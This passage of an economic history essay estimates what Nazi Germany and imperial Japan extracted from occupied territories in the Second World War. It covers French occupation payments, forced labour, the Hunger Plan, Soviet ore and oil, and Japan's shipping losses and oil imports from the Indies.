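Liberman's rule of thumb is that a vassal is worth half as much as a committed ally. He calls this conservative, which is true by British or German standards, but it is about right by American ones. It is harder to know how much each country would have mobilized under its own government. Belgium might have come close to the British rate. Denmark was neutral and lightly armed, so Germany probably got more military use out of the Danish economy than the Danes ever had.

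### How France paid for its own occupation

German forces looted a great deal in 1940, but afterwards they mostly bought what they wanted with their victims' money. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) explains how this worked in France. Germany charged France 20 million marks a day for the troops occupying it, far more than the troops cost. The French central bank credited the money to a German account, and German officials spent it on French goods. A French inspector of finances later wrote that the Germans had always paid properly, but "they paid with the money that they stole from us".

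The French negotiators protested that Germany would be able to "buy the whole of France". Hans Hemmen, the head of the German economic delegation, reminded them of the reparations Germany had owed under the Treaty of Versailles.

Germany also fixed the exchange rate at 20 francs to the mark, which overvalued the mark by at least half. The daily charge came to 400 million francs at this rate, but would have been at most about 267 million at a fair one. The overvalued mark made French goods cheap for German buyers.

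Germany also used trade to take goods without paying, under a clearing agreement like those of the 1930s. France sold Germany far more than it received in return. French exporters got francs, and Germany's debt grew to 118.8 billion francs by the end of 1943. That December the French finance minister, Pierre Cathala, was still claiming that Germany would one day pay.

The French government at Vichy decided how to pay the occupation charges. It covered 30 per cent through taxes, 36 per cent through borrowing and 34 per cent by creating money, and it used rationing and price controls to hold back inflation. Because a French government did this work, Germany could collect a huge tribute at little cost to itself.

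| Year | French payments (billion francs) | Share of that year's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 (from June) | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 (until the liberation) | 206.3 | 27.9% |

The payments rose as Germany gave up hope of a short war. At first, German officials wanted to turn France back into a largely agricultural country. They committed to using French industry only after the attack on the Soviet Union stalled in the winter of 1941–42. The percentages are probably a little high, because official output figures leave out the black market.

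After adjustment for inflation, the payments came to 111 per cent of France's 1939 output, or roughly 27 per cent a year over about fifty months of occupation. The historian Alan Milward's estimate of what German forces seized outright would add about a third of a year's output to the total and bring the annual rate to around 35 per cent. These figures include the real cost of the garrison, which Liberman subtracts, but they are close enough to his average to make it believable. By comparison, the reparations Germany was supposed to pay after the First World War came to 83 per cent of one year's output, and Germany defaulted on them.

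Germany used similar accounts at the central banks of Belgium, the Netherlands and Norway. In eastern Europe it created new central banks for the same purpose, according to Scherner and White in *Paying for Hitler's War* (2016). In some countries German authorities bought a quarter or more of national output this way.

### Estimates for the whole of occupied Europe

Scherner and White report that money from abroad covered between a quarter and a third of Germany's war costs. The historian Hein Klemann gives a similar figure in a chapter of *The Economics of the Second World War* (2020), edited by Broadberry and Harrison. He and Sergei Kudryashov estimate that occupied Europe contributed 93.6 billion marks. Unpaid booty and forced labour bring the total to 118.2 billion, or 28.6 per cent of Germany's war costs.

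Some earlier estimates were much lower. Kurt Hunscha, an economist at a German bank, compiled trade figures that Albert Speer's lawyers used at Nuremberg to play down the exploitation. Davie (2019), in *The contribution of Occupied Europe to the German wartime economy*, points out that such figures leave out anything that never passed through Germany. For example, French firms poured concrete for coastal fortifications, Polish firms sent munitions straight to the eastern front, and Russian farmers fed the German army locally.

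Davie's survey of recent research suggests that occupied Europe added 10 to 15 per cent to the German economy in any one year. This is consistent with Klemann's figure of a quarter, which is a share of the war's cost rather than of output. If a war takes 50 to 60 per cent of a country's output, a quarter of its cost is 12 to 15 per cent of output.

The historian Götz Aly put the share far higher, at 70 per cent. In his breakdown, which the economic historian Adam Tooze sets out in *chartbook 186 solicitous dictatorship*, ordinary Germans paid 10 per cent and German businesses and the well-off paid 20 per cent. The rest came from plunder, first from German and Austrian Jews and then from Europe. These shares add up to 100 per cent but leave out the government's heavy borrowing from Germans, so 70 per cent is almost certainly too high.

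Klemann regards even 28.6 per cent as a failure. Before the war, the occupied economies were together about twice the size of Germany's, so if Germany had exploited them as heavily as its own, they would have paid for about two-thirds of the war. Liberman is more impressed because he compares Germany's gains with the liberal prediction that a conqueror would get very little.

Klemann and Liberman also seem to disagree about the west. Klemann estimates that western Europe, whose economies had been 86 per cent as large as Germany's, contributed 75.6 billion marks. If Germany itself bore the 71.4 per cent of war costs that occupied Europe didn't, each unit of western output contributed about 30 per cent as much as a unit of German output. Germany held the west for only about four of the war's five and a half years, and allowing for this raises the figure to nearly 40 per cent. Liberman's figures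 imply 63 per cent. The gap is partly because Klemann's regional totals leave out booty and forced labour, and different ways of handling prices and exchange rates may explain more of it. Liberman's rule of a half lies between the two results and seems a safer guide than 63 per cent.

### Why the west did not produce more weapons

In *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), Tooze accepts that occupied Europe paid for about a quarter of the war, but he considers its direct arms production small. Klemann quotes him saying that economic activity in Belgium, the Netherlands and above all France "collapsed, never to recover".

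Klemann thinks Tooze's description is wrong for most of the west. He finds that German orders produced a boom from late 1940 until the autumn of 1941, and that western Europe reached full employment for the first time since 1929. The Dutch records, which are the best, suggest that output in the Netherlands was only 14 per cent below its earlier level at its lowest point, in 1944, including a modest allowance for the black market. Dutch industry had substantially more capacity in 1945 than in 1940. France fits Tooze's description better, since legal economic activity there fell by about half. France also supplied roughly half of what Germany took from the west.

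French factories were short of coal and raw materials because Germany had too little of both and Nazi leaders put German factories first. As a result, Klemann argues, France contributed only 955 marks per person, compared with 1,667 in the Netherlands and 2,379 in Norway. At the Dutch rate, France would have provided another 30 billion marks. Neither Klemann nor Liberman thinks that sabotage or resistance explains much of the shortfall. Davie describes how French and Dutch firms tried to supply the German army in 1941 and 1942, but failed once they had used up their stocks and their subcontractors stopped delivering parts. The Germans found it easier to move the machines and workers to Germany.

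The conquests had made Germany's shortages worse. France, Belgium and the Netherlands had relied on overseas trade, and the British blockade cut them off from it as soon as Germany occupied them. Kim Christian Priemel notes in *Occupying Ukraine* (2015) that Europe as a whole could not replace South African chromite or American molybdenum and cotton. The captured factories needed imports as much as Germany's own did, which gave Germany another reason to want Soviet raw materials.

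Jonas Scherner puts the contribution of the occupied economies higher than Tooze does. He estimates that countries under German occupation or influence produced or paid for between a quarter and a third of Germany's munitions and materials. This doesn't necessarily contradict Tooze, because a shell made in Germany could count towards Scherner's figure if another country had paid for it. Belgian cloth or French cement could also free German factories to make tanks. Scherner and White report that France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany. Tooze's low estimate is therefore more convincing for finished weapons than for war production as a whole.

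### Forced labour

Germany also needed workers. Its civilian workforce fell from 39 million in 1939 to 29 million in 1944 as the army took more men. More than seven million foreigners worked in Germany during the war, and most of them were forced to.

Klemann describes a "hunt for labour" across occupied Europe. The authorities ordered young men, and sometimes young women, to report to a railway station for transport to Germany. When many went into hiding, police rounded people up in cinemas, at football matches and on the street. Workers from eastern Europe lived in barracks, wore marked clothing, and worked longer hours than Germans for less pay and less food.

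From 1942 the Germans also took young men from western Europe to work in Germany, and two others hid for each one they caught. So the local economy lost up to three workers for every one that Germany gained, though some of those in hiding must have worked unofficially. The more fanatical Nazis had pushed for these round-ups because they were disappointed with what factories in the occupied countries delivered, and the round-ups reduced deliveries further.

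Scherner and White cite an estimate that foreign labour was worth about 10 per cent of German war spending, which would be about 41 billion marks. This is much more than the 24.6 billion that Klemann adds for forced labour and booty together, perhaps because it also covers foreigners who came voluntarily. On either estimate, foreign workers contributed a substantial share of what Germany gained from conquest.

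Aircraft output by weight doubled between February and July 1944. Speer's ministry claimed the credit, but Tooze argues that much of the increase came from earlier preparations. The most important was the Air Ministry's recruitment of about 560,000 workers, and the SS had supplied some 100,000 concentration camp prisoners. By the summer of 1944, prisoners working for the SS produced about 35 per cent of the output credited to the Messerschmitt fighter factory at Regensburg. Flossenbürg was one of the camps that supplied the factory, and at least 20,000 people died there and in its subcamps.

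In March 1944 Germany occupied Hungary, until then its ally, and that May it began deporting Hungarian Jews to Auschwitz. The officials in charge of fighter production were counting on some of them as workers. They received a complaint that the first trains had brought only "children, women, and old men with whom very little can be done". The SS murdered most of the people on the trains. Of the 509,000 Jews whom Germany deported from Hungary, a little over 120,000 survived the war as forced labourers. Estimates of what Germany gained from foreign labour include the survivors' work but do not account for the people who were murdered.

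### What Germany expected from the Soviet Union

Priemel writes that when Germany invaded the Soviet Union, its main supplier of raw materials, in June 1941, it was trying to take by force what it had been getting through trade, and more. Hitler's directive of December 1940 called for an advance to a line from Arkhangelsk, in the far north, to the mouth of the Volga. The army would capture Moscow, Leningrad and the coalfields of eastern Ukraine. The air force would bomb the industry of the Ural mountains, beyond the line, so Germany planned to destroy one of the Soviet Union's main industrial regions without gaining anything from it.

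General Georg Thomas, who ran the armed forces' procurement office, at first doubted the economic case for invading the Soviet Union. Once he understood that Hitler had decided to invade, he wrote a largely optimistic memorandum in February 1941. It concentrated on Ukraine, where the Donets basin had produced 60 per cent of the Soviet Union's soft coal and the Kryvyi Rih district 61.5 per cent of its iron ore. Ukraine had also supplied more than a third of Soviet manganese, which steelmakers need. Thomas paid less attention to the region's steelworks, although they had made more than half of Soviet crude steel.

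Herbert Backe, who in practice ran the agriculture ministry, was more careful than his reputation suggests. According to second-hand reports, he told Hitler that Ukraine was the only Soviet territory that might be useful, because the other regions within reach had to import food.

Finance Minister Lutz Schwerin von Krosigk and Field Marshal Fedor von Bock, who was to command the central army group, thought Germany might lose more in men and materials by invading the Soviet Union than it would gain. The invasion would also cut off Soviet imports for some time and close Germany's overland route to East Asia.

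### The plan to starve tens of millions of people

Ukraine had too little spare grain to solve Germany's food problem as long as it fed the rest of the Soviet Union. Backe proposed to cut off most of northern and central Russia, including the big industrial cities, from Ukrainian grain. This would free several million tons for Germany and the parts of western Europe it controlled. The people who had depended on that grain would starve.

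Senior officials from several ministries discussed the scheme, which historians call the Hunger Plan, on 2 May 1941, seven weeks before the invasion. In their record of the meeting, they accepted that "tens of millions" of people would die. The officials who had doubts about the invasion objected to the economic forecasts but, Priemel finds, not to the mass killing. Backe's calculations relied on starvation to turn a region with a food deficit into one with a surplus. The starvation also served the wider Nazi aim of emptying Russia of people and industry.

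Germany never gained enough control to carry out the plan in full. It could not seal off every city or stop peasants from trading food. But it deliberately starved Leningrad and several other cities, and it gave Soviet prisoners of war far too little to eat. About three million of them died in captivity, mostly from hunger, disease and cold. Many died in the first winter, shortly before Germany began rounding up large numbers of workers in the same territories.

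In a chapter of the Broadberry and Harrison collection, Cormac Ó Gráda finds that the famine conditions of 1918–19 did not return to Germany in the Second World War, but that there was mass starvation in the Soviet Union and famine in Greece. Food from occupied Europe, along with better rationing, helped to prevent the repeat of First World War hunger that Hitler had feared, but people elsewhere died because Germany took that food.

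### What the east yielded

| | What German planners hoped for | What Germany got |
|---|---|---|
| Grain | Several million tons for Germany and western Europe | Mostly food for its own armies in the east |
| Coal | The coalfield that had mined 60% of Soviet soft coal | A small fraction of prewar output |
| Iron and manganese ore | The main Soviet iron mines and over a third of Soviet manganese | Control of the main mines until February 1944 |
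| Oil | The oilfields of the Caucasus | Almost nothing |

The German armies in the east, with millions of men and hundreds of thousands of horses, ate a large part of the food they seized. This still helped Germany, which would otherwise have had to supply them, but much less food reached Germany than the planners had promised.

In the Donets basin, Soviet workers had flooded mines and removed or wrecked machinery before retreating. German planners had also expected to let much of Ukraine's industry decay, because they wanted the region to supply food and raw materials. Priemel finds that they began substantial rebuilding only after their first hopes had failed.

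Germany did worst with oil. In August 1942 its troops captured Maikop, the nearest of the main Caucasian oilfields. Soviet crews had wrecked the wells, and German engineers had produced hardly any oil by the time the army had to retreat in January 1943. German troops never reached the far larger fields around Baku. At the end of 1943, according to Tooze, Germany's only source of imported petrol was Romania, an ally, not a conquered country.

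Ore was the main success. The German army held the manganese mines at Nikopol and the iron mines at Kryvyi Rih until February 1944. Priemel believes that without Ukraine's raw materials the German war machine would probably have ground to a halt well before 1945. If he is right, these mines were worth far more to Germany than their value in marks suggests, because a small amount of manganese goes into a large amount of steel. But Mark Harrison, in the same collection as Klemann's chapter, urges care with such claims, citing the economist Mançur Olson's finding that industrial economies under blockade or bombing could generally find substitutes for supposedly essential goods. Losing the ore earlier would certainly have hurt Germany, but it might have adapted and kept fighting for longer than Priemel expects.

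Klemann's regional estimates show how little the east contributed in money and how much its people suffered.

| Region | Contribution (billion marks) | Contribution per person (marks) | Share of the prewar population that died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 75.6 | 1,170 | 1.3% |
| Greece and Yugoslavia | 4.5 | 420 | 5.9% |
| Poland, the Baltic states and the Soviet Union | 9.3 | 90 | 14.0% |

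The deaths include soldiers, murdered Jews and other civilians. The last figure appears to be based on the population of the whole Soviet Union, so the share who died in the areas Germany occupied was probably higher.

Western Europe contributed thirteen times as much per person as the east, although its output per person before the war had been only about twice as high. Poverty explains more of the difference than that ratio suggests, because poor people need most of what they produce to stay alive. The contribution figures leave out forced labour, much of which came from the east, but crediting the east with all 41 billion marks' worth of foreign labour would still leave its contribution below 500 marks per person.

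Fighting and plunder caused much of the damage. German offensives moved the front east in the spring, and Soviet offensives pushed it back in the winter. Armies lived off the land behind the front, and when they retreated they destroyed whatever they couldn't take with them. According to the Wilson Center's summary of Klemann and Kudryashov's book *Occupied Economies*, plunder led to partisan warfare and the collapse of normal society. Partisans made it harder for Germany to collect grain and run trains. German troops responded by burning villages and killing people, which left fewer who could bring in the next harvest.

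It is hard to say how much more a less murderous occupier would have gained. Priemel argues that racial ideology and economic calculation worked together in Ukraine, where the brutality that wrecked the economy also forced ore and labour out of it. Klemann concludes that Nazi racism mattered less than what a country could produce and how near it was to the fighting. He notes that the Czechs, whom the Nazis also considered racially inferior, died at rates close to those of western Europe. Priemel's view better fits the evidence from Poland and the Soviet Union. Most of Poland was far from the front between the summer of 1941 and 1944, yet it lost a much larger share of its people than the Czech lands did, and the Hunger Plan was ready before the fighting in the Soviet Union began.

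### Which conquests added to German power

The Czech lands and the industrial west were cumulative resources, at least while Germany held them. They added far more to its war effort than they cost to occupy, and Germany used some of what they provided for further conquests. Van Evera pointed out that Czech vehicles helped to defeat France, and Scherner and White describe research showing that Germany spent a considerable part of the French occupation payments on the eastern front.

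The Soviet territories look much more like a burden. The east as a whole, including Poland, contributed 9.3 billion marks, a little over 2 per cent of what the war cost Germany, while most of the German army was fighting there. Ukrainian ore and the labour of deportees were valuable, but they hardly made up for the cost of the campaign and the loss of Soviet trade. Krosigk and Bock had judged this better than Thomas did. A quick Soviet defeat would have made the occupation cheaper, but Germany would still have taken over flooded mines and wrecked oil wells.

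Danchev thinks even the western gains are "profoundly misleading", because Liberman counts what a conqueror takes from its victims and leaves out what other powers do in response. Liberman himself accepts that such responses make most expansion dangerous and unprofitable. His figures can therefore show that France was worth having once Germany had conquered it, but not that Germany was right to start the war.

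Hitler had expected to gain from farmland cleared of its inhabitants, but Germany gained most where it left industrial workers in their jobs. To keep Czech factories and mines running, it set official rations there higher than anywhere else in occupied Europe.

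## How much did Japan gain from its empire?

Japan gained most from the territories nearest to it. Korea and Taiwan had helped to feed Japan for decades. Manchuria produced coal and iron, but it required a great deal of Japanese capital, and its output fell far short of the army's targets. Occupied China had good ore and coking coal, but holding it tied down a large army. Southeast Asia had the oil for which Japan had gone to war. Japanese engineers soon got the wells working again, but Japan could not keep shipping the oil home.

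Germany could move Belgian steel and Ukrainian ore by train, but almost everything Japan took from its empire had to cross water, even if only the strait between Korea and Japan.

### Korea, Taiwan and Manchuria

Japan had ruled Taiwan since 1895 and Korea since 1910, long before its officers began planning for total war. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *The War Against Japanese Transportation 1941-1945* (1947), prewar Japan got about 20 per cent of its calories from abroad or from its colonies, including a fifth of its rice and almost all of its sugar. Most of the rice came from Korea and Taiwan, and most of the sugar from Taiwan. Japan could pay for both in yen, so they cost it none of the dollars it needed for oil. (Koreans ate less rice as these exports grew, and many made do with millet from Manchuria.)

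Manchuria needed far more investment. Okazaki and Okubo report that from 1932 to 1936 the Kwantung Army concentrated on suppressing resistance and on setting up infrastructure, a currency and public finances. It gave each essential industry to a semi-public monopoly. Many of its officers distrusted big business, and army staff wrote in a December 1931 paper that Japanese capitalists would not be allowed to monopolise the profits. This probably discouraged private investors.

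The army's plan of May 1937 then set very high targets for 1941. They were well above the Manchurian targets of that January.

| | Manchuria's target for 1941 | Manchuria's output in 1941 | Share of target | Japan's own output in 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal (tons) | 38 million | 24.5 million | 65% | 62.4 million |
| Iron ore (tons) | 12 million | 4.2 million | 35% | 3.0 million |
| Pig iron (tons) | 4 million | 1.4 million | 36% | 4.7 million |
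| Steel products (tons) | 3 million | 0.46 million | 15% | 4.4 million |
| Heavy oil (kilolitres) | 1 million | 0.13 million | 13% | 0.47 million |
| Aluminium (tons) | 30,000 | About 10,000 | About a third | 70,000 |

Manchuria came closest to its target in coal and did much worse in steel and oil, which needed more machinery. Japan was short of machinery once the war in China began. The targets were also unrealistic, and Manchuria did better measured against its earlier capacity. In 1941 it mined 80 per cent more coal than its mines could produce at the end of 1936, and made about two-thirds more pig iron than its furnaces could make then.

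Japan's own steelworks also missed their target. Their output of steel products barely changed between 1936 and 1941, although pig iron output more than doubled. This was partly because pig iron was replacing scrap from the United States. The investment made Japan less dependent on those imports, but it didn't give the army much more steel.

It is harder to say whether Manchuria repaid what Japan put into it. From 1933 onwards Japan usually sold Manchuria more than it bought there. A trade surplus normally earns a country money it can spend elsewhere, but Manchuria paid largely with capital that Japan had supplied. The machines Japan sent could not equip factories at home. Takahashi had warned that Manchuria would drain capital, and the figures for the late 1930s mostly support him. In 1939, eight years after seizing Manchuria, Japan still got only 22 per cent of its imported iron ore from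 Korea, Manchuria and China together. Manchuria supplied less than 1 per cent of Japan's petroleum imports by value in 1940. Northern Manchuria contained one of Asia's largest oilfields, at Daqing, but nobody found it until 1959.

Liberman treats the Japanese empire as further support for his argument that a ruthless conqueror can profit from a modern economy. But he adds that the conqueror must also keep strategic aims from overriding economic ones and hold the territory long enough to recover its investment there.

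Korea and Taiwan met these conditions fairly well, but Manchuria had too little time. A blast furnace begun in 1938 might take two or three years to produce iron and many more to repay its cost. In August 1945 the Soviet army overran Manchuria and carried off much of its industrial machinery. Japan might well have profited from Manchuria over thirty years of peace, but the officers who built up its industry wanted that industry for a war they expected much sooner.

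### Occupied China

The war that began in 1937 gave Japan access to north China's high-quality iron ore and coking coal, both scarce in Japan and Manchuria. The ore became more important after 1941 because the crossing from China was short and, for most of the war, fairly safe from American submarines. Japan had conquered richer sources in Southeast Asia but had few ships to spare for such heavy cargo. Okazaki and Okubo find that China, domestic mines and existing stocks kept Japan's supply of iron ore fairly high until 1944.

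Japan kept well over half a million soldiers in China to hold these mines. These troops controlled the cities and railways but much less of the countryside between them, so guerrillas could cut the railway from a mine to its port without capturing either. In August 1940 Communist forces attacked railways across north China and wrecked the Jingxing coal mine, which supplied coking coal. Japanese troops responded by burning villages, killing civilians and seizing grain. This made it harder for the guerrillas to find food but also ruined farms that might have supplied the occupiers.

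Japan also had more trouble than Germany in making conquered people pay for the occupation. In France, a working government taxed, borrowed and rationed on Germany's behalf. The client governments Japan set up in China could do little of this outside the towns, so the occupation relied heavily on printing money. At first Japan could buy coal and cotton cheaply with the new notes. But the supply of goods didn't keep up with the supply of notes, so prices rose and farmers hid their crops or sold them across the lines. Japan then had to print more notes to buy the same amount of coal. In the north, the notes also competed with the fapi, the Chinese government's currency since 1935, which many people trusted more.

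Transport was a problem even on China's rivers. As ore from elsewhere became harder to ship, Japan took more from the Tayeh mines on the Yangtze. Shipments peaked in mid-1943. American aircraft based in China then attacked the river traffic, and large ships stopped sailing by day above Nanjing. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, Japan lost the entire increase within about three months, though it still held the mines.

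The northern ore and coking coal may well have been worth the effort of guarding the mines and railways that supplied them. But the occupation as a whole almost certainly wasn't worthwhile, since most of the army was holding or fighting over land that supplied little of what Japan needed.

### A barrel of oil from Sumatra

Japan captured the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies within about two months, starting in January 1942. The retreating Dutch had sabotaged many of the wells and refineries, as Soviet crews did at Maikop later that year, but Japan repaired the damage much more successfully than Germany did at Maikop. Oil technicians travelled with the invading troops. *Choke Hold* (Wolborsky, 1994) reports that by the end of 1943 they had restored crude production to 76 per cent of its 1940 level and output of refined products to 45 per cent.

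Crude oil from southern Sumatra went to the refineries at Palembang and then down the Musi River to the sea. In August 1944 eight American bombers dropped sixteen mines in the river. The mines sank or damaged seven ships and stopped oil shipments on the river for a month.

A tanker leaving the river mouth might call at Singapore, the main refuelling base for the Japanese fleet, where the navy could burn the oil at once. If the oil was bound for Japan, the tanker still had nearly 5,000 kilometres to go. It usually sailed up the coast of Indochina and past the Luzon Strait, between the Philippines and Taiwan, where American submarines gathered from late 1943. It then crossed the East China Sea to a port in southern Japan.

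Oil from Borneo made a similar journey until American bombers attacked the island's refineries in the autumn of 1944. Damage to a refinery in the Indies also created more work for the tankers. Fuel refined in Borneo could go straight to a nearby naval base, but if the refinery was not working, one tanker had to take the crude to Japan and another had to bring the refined fuel back south.

| | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
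|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil reaching Japan | Low but rising | Peaks at 1.75 million barrels in August | 300,000 barrels in October | Stops by April |
| Large tankers sunk | 2 | 23 | 131 | 103 |

Japanese planners' oil forecasts were about right for the first two years of the war. In October 1941 Suzuki forecast 2.6 million tons of new oil in the second year and 5.3 million in the third. At roughly seven barrels to the ton, that is about 1.5 million and 3.1 million barrels a month. His forecast included oil made in Japan, but imports alone came close to it at their peak. By October 1944, near the end of the third year, imports were about a tenth of his forecast.

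Even the peak rate, kept up for a year, would have brought in only 21 million barrels. Japan had used more than 25 million a year in peacetime.

The trade statistics in Okazaki and Okubo compare what Japan gained with what it gave up. In 1940 it bought 57 million yen's worth of petroleum from the parts of Southeast Asia it later conquered, and 270 million yen's worth from the United States. In 1943 it imported 77 million yen's worth from the conquered territories and almost nothing from the United States. So Japan got only 20 million yen more from the south than it had when it was an ordinary customer, and it had lost a supplier worth more than thirteen times that increase. (The figures take no account of changing prices, and they may leave out oil that the armed forces shipped for themselves.)

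Meanwhile the refineries in the Indies had more oil than they could ship. Wolborsky reports that they cut their output and burned some products or pumped them back into the ground, even as Japan's stocks ran down. Japan still held Sumatra's oilfields when it surrendered. The United States had not needed to recapture them, because holding the oilfields did not give Japan control of the shipping route from them.

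The navy tried to avoid this problem by basing part of its fleet near the oil, at Singapore. But its ammunition came from Japan, along the same dangerous route. Admiral Toyoda Soemu, who commanded the fleet in 1944, explained after the war that if Japan lost the Philippines, his ships would be unable to get fuel in home waters or ammunition in the south.

### Too few ships and too few escorts

Japan was short of merchant ships before the United States had sunk any. In 1937 its own ships carried only about 54 per cent of its foreign trade, and foreign ships carried the rest. It lost the use of those ships as war approached, and it captured only 823,000 tons of shipping in its conquests. It entered the war with about 6 million tons, of which the army and navy took 4.1 million. That left 1.9 million to supply the civilian economy, which included most of the arms industry.

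Japan's army, navy and civilian authorities ran their ships separately for most of the war. An army ship that had carried troops south could come home empty, passing an empty civilian ship on its way south to fetch ore. Planners had expected the armed forces to return many of their ships once the conquests were complete, but the conquests created hundreds of new garrisons that needed supplies by sea.

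These figures come from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, which the American government set up in November 1944 to study the effects of air attack and help plan the country's future forces. The Survey had an obvious interest in finding that bombing worked, which makes its transport study more credible when it credits submarines with most of the sinkings. The researchers combined about fifty incomplete Japanese lists, checked them ship by ship against American records, and thought their totals were at least 95 per cent accurate. Their estimates of how much sooner Japan would have collapsed under a different choice of targets are less reliable.

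The Japanese navy had studied how Britain protected its merchant ships in the First World War, but it made little use of what it learned. It wanted to win a decisive battle between fleets, and escorting tankers wouldn't help it do that. Okazaki and Okubo describe how Oi Atsushi, a naval officer, tried before the war to persuade his colleagues that shipping oil from the Indies to Japan would be harder than obtaining it there, but they didn't agree. The navy created a headquarters for escorting merchant ships only in November 1943. At its opening, Nagano, still the navy's chief of staff, compared this to calling a doctor for a patient who was already critically ill.

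American submarines began attacking merchant ships on the first day of the war, but they did badly at first because there were few of them and their torpedoes often failed to explode. Even so, Japan lost about a million tons of cargo ships in 1942, already the most its planners had expected to lose in a year. The Americans did not finish fixing the torpedoes until the autumn of 1943, but codebreakers told submarine captains where convoys would be. In the third quarter of that year, Japan lost more than 600,000 tons of cargo ships. The captains also began to hunt in groups.

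American submarines sank few Japanese tankers until the navy made tankers their top target in late 1943. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey thought that concentrating on tankers from mid-1942 might have caused an acute fuel shortage in Japan by the end of 1943, a year before one occurred. If so, Japan's oil imports held up as well as they did partly because American submarines were targeting other ships.

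Oil imports began to fall after August 1943, although the tanker fleet kept growing until November. Ships lost time waiting for convoys to form and for short-range escorts to refuel, each convoy moved only as fast as its slowest ship, and safer routes were longer. A tanker that made four voyages a year instead of five would deliver a fifth less oil. Japan lost this capacity and still got poor protection, because it had few escort ships and their equipment for detecting submarines was bad.

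One convoy of eight freighters and four loaded tankers left Saigon on 9 January 1945 with six escorts. On 12 January aircraft from American carriers attacked it off the coast of Indochina and sank or drove ashore every freighter and tanker. Only three of the escorts reached port. Japan gave up running convoys to Singapore in March.

From late March, American bombers dropped mines in the Shimonoseki Strait, through which much of Japan's coastal shipping passed, and then in the ports that served Korea. In May the mines sank or disabled about one in three ships that tried to pass through the strait. The mining reduced traffic from Korea and China, which submarines had never stopped. The short crossing had protected trade with the nearer part of the empire only until American forces could reach it. By the surrender, Japan had 650,000 tons of usable steel shipping in its home waters, or 12 per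 cent of the fleet it had started with.

### How Japan adapted

Okazaki and Okubo argue that Japan coped with the blockade better than one would expect from these losses. In 1942 the navy took charge of merchant shipbuilding and had each private yard concentrate on one or two standard designs. Workers welded ships together from large prefabricated sections, and designers accepted slower ships with shorter working lives to save time and steel. Japan built about 120,000 tons of cargo ships and tankers a quarter in 1942 and roughly 450,000 to 550,000 a quarter in 1944. It also converted many cargo ships into tankers.

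Okazaki and Okubo estimate that Japan's shipping capacity would have collapsed much earlier if construction and conversion had stayed at the 1942 rate. Even so, the new ships couldn't keep up with the losses. Japan lost more than 1.3 million tons of shipping in the last three months of 1944, during the battle for the Philippines.

The steel industry made a similar effort after the American scrap embargo of 1940 and produced more pig iron. The government also collected scrap from public buildings, then from businesses, and from November 1942 from households. It closed factories it considered inessential and melted down their machines. Scrap from within Japan rose from 2.1 million tons in 1939 to 4.3 million in 1943, while imports fell from 2.6 million to 30,000.

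Total imports fell by 55 per cent in real terms between 1940 and 1944, yet national output in 1944 was within 1 per cent of its 1940 level. This is impressive, but it overstates how well Japan adapted, because a textile mill could be melted down only once and a ship built to last a few years would soon need replacing. Much of the burden also fell on households. Calories per person had been falling since 1937, and a government survey of December 1943 found that children in industrial areas, though not those in farming and fishing areas, were growing less than children born seven years earlier had at the same ages. Cox found similar damage in the measurements of German schoolchildren from the First World War.

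Adaptation worked for steel until about the end of 1943 and failed altogether in early 1945. Monthly output of steel ingots fell from 700,000 tons in December 1943 to 300,000 in June 1945. Japan could replace scrap with pig iron and collected metal, but it had no comparable substitute for oil. The target for synthetic fuel was 14 million barrels in 1943, but output in the programme's best year was 1.5 million.

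### Bauxite and rice

The aircraft industry depended on aluminium, and aluminium producers had the same problem as the oil refineries. Japan made about 70,000 tons of aluminium in 1941, up from almost nothing in 1936, but it needed bauxite from overseas. Conquering the Indies and Malaya gave it more than enough of the ore. When shipments stopped, aluminium output fell by 76 per cent in one year.

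Japan also conquered or controlled Burma, Thailand and Indochina, the great rice exporters of mainland Southeast Asia. Harvests in Japan were suffering from a shortage of workers and imported fertiliser, and the fishing catch had fallen by more than half. The exporters' surplus rice would have been very useful, but rice takes up a lot of space in a ship.

By April 1945, in the fourth year of the war, the empire could properly supply neither Japan's people nor its factories, and Japan had to choose between shipping food and raw materials. It gave almost all its remaining shipping to grain, soybeans and salt, mostly from nearby parts of the continent, and left the arms factories to use up their stocks. Okazaki and Okubo attribute this choice to fear of unrest at home.

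### Forced labour and famine

Output figures also don't show where much of the labour came from. Japan counted as nearly self-sufficient in ordinary coal, its main source of energy, but Smith points out in *Beyond The Bridge on the River Kwai* that coal production depended largely on forced Korean labour. Some apparently domestic Japanese output was therefore a gain from empire, much as German aircraft output included the work of foreign labourers and prisoners.

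By Smith's count, Japan put at least 15 million Asians to work across its wartime empire, most of them against their will. They dug minerals and built roads, airfields and boats, often with too little food, and a great many died. Japan had some of them build a railway between Thailand and Burma because Allied submarines threatened the sea route to its army in Burma. About 12,000 Allied prisoners and tens of thousands of Asian labourers died building it.

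The breakdown of transport also starved people inside the empire. Famine killed between several hundred thousand and two million people in northern Vietnam in 1944–45. The Japanese and the French colonial authorities had requisitioned rice there, and storms had damaged the harvest. In other years rice from the south would have made up some of the shortage, but American bombing had cut the railway and made coastal shipping dangerous. The south was also short of coal, so power stations in Saigon burned rice that couldn't be transported.

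## Why did the gains from conquest not bring victory?

By the summer of 1942, Germany, Japan and their allies held territory whose prewar output was nearly equal to that of their opponents' territory, excluding China. They still lost, because they were now fighting the Soviet Union and the United States, and American output was growing by more than captured land could add to their own. Hitler had not accounted for this kind of response in his 1937 calculations, while Nagano, the Japanese naval chief, had considered it in 1941 but had no way to counter it.

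### The balance of output

Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, estimates that in 1938 Britain, France, Poland and Czechoslovakia, together with the British and French empires, produced 1.4 times as much as Germany, Italy, Japan and their colonies. This ratio overstates the Allies' advantage, because much of their output came from poor colonies such as India, which could spare little for a war. Britain and France by themselves produced only 0.7 times as much as Germany, Italy and Japan.

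Over the next four years the Axis doubled the economy under its control, from $751 billion to $1,552 billion in 1990 dollars, by Harrison's estimate, which counts each territory at its 1938 output. Most of the increase came from conquest, and some from alliances with smaller states such as Romania and Hungary. The Allies lost France and much other territory but gained the United States and the Soviet Union. By 1942 their total was 1.3 times that of the Axis, or 1.1 times without China, which Harrison considers a doubtful military asset because of its civil war and its losses to Japan.

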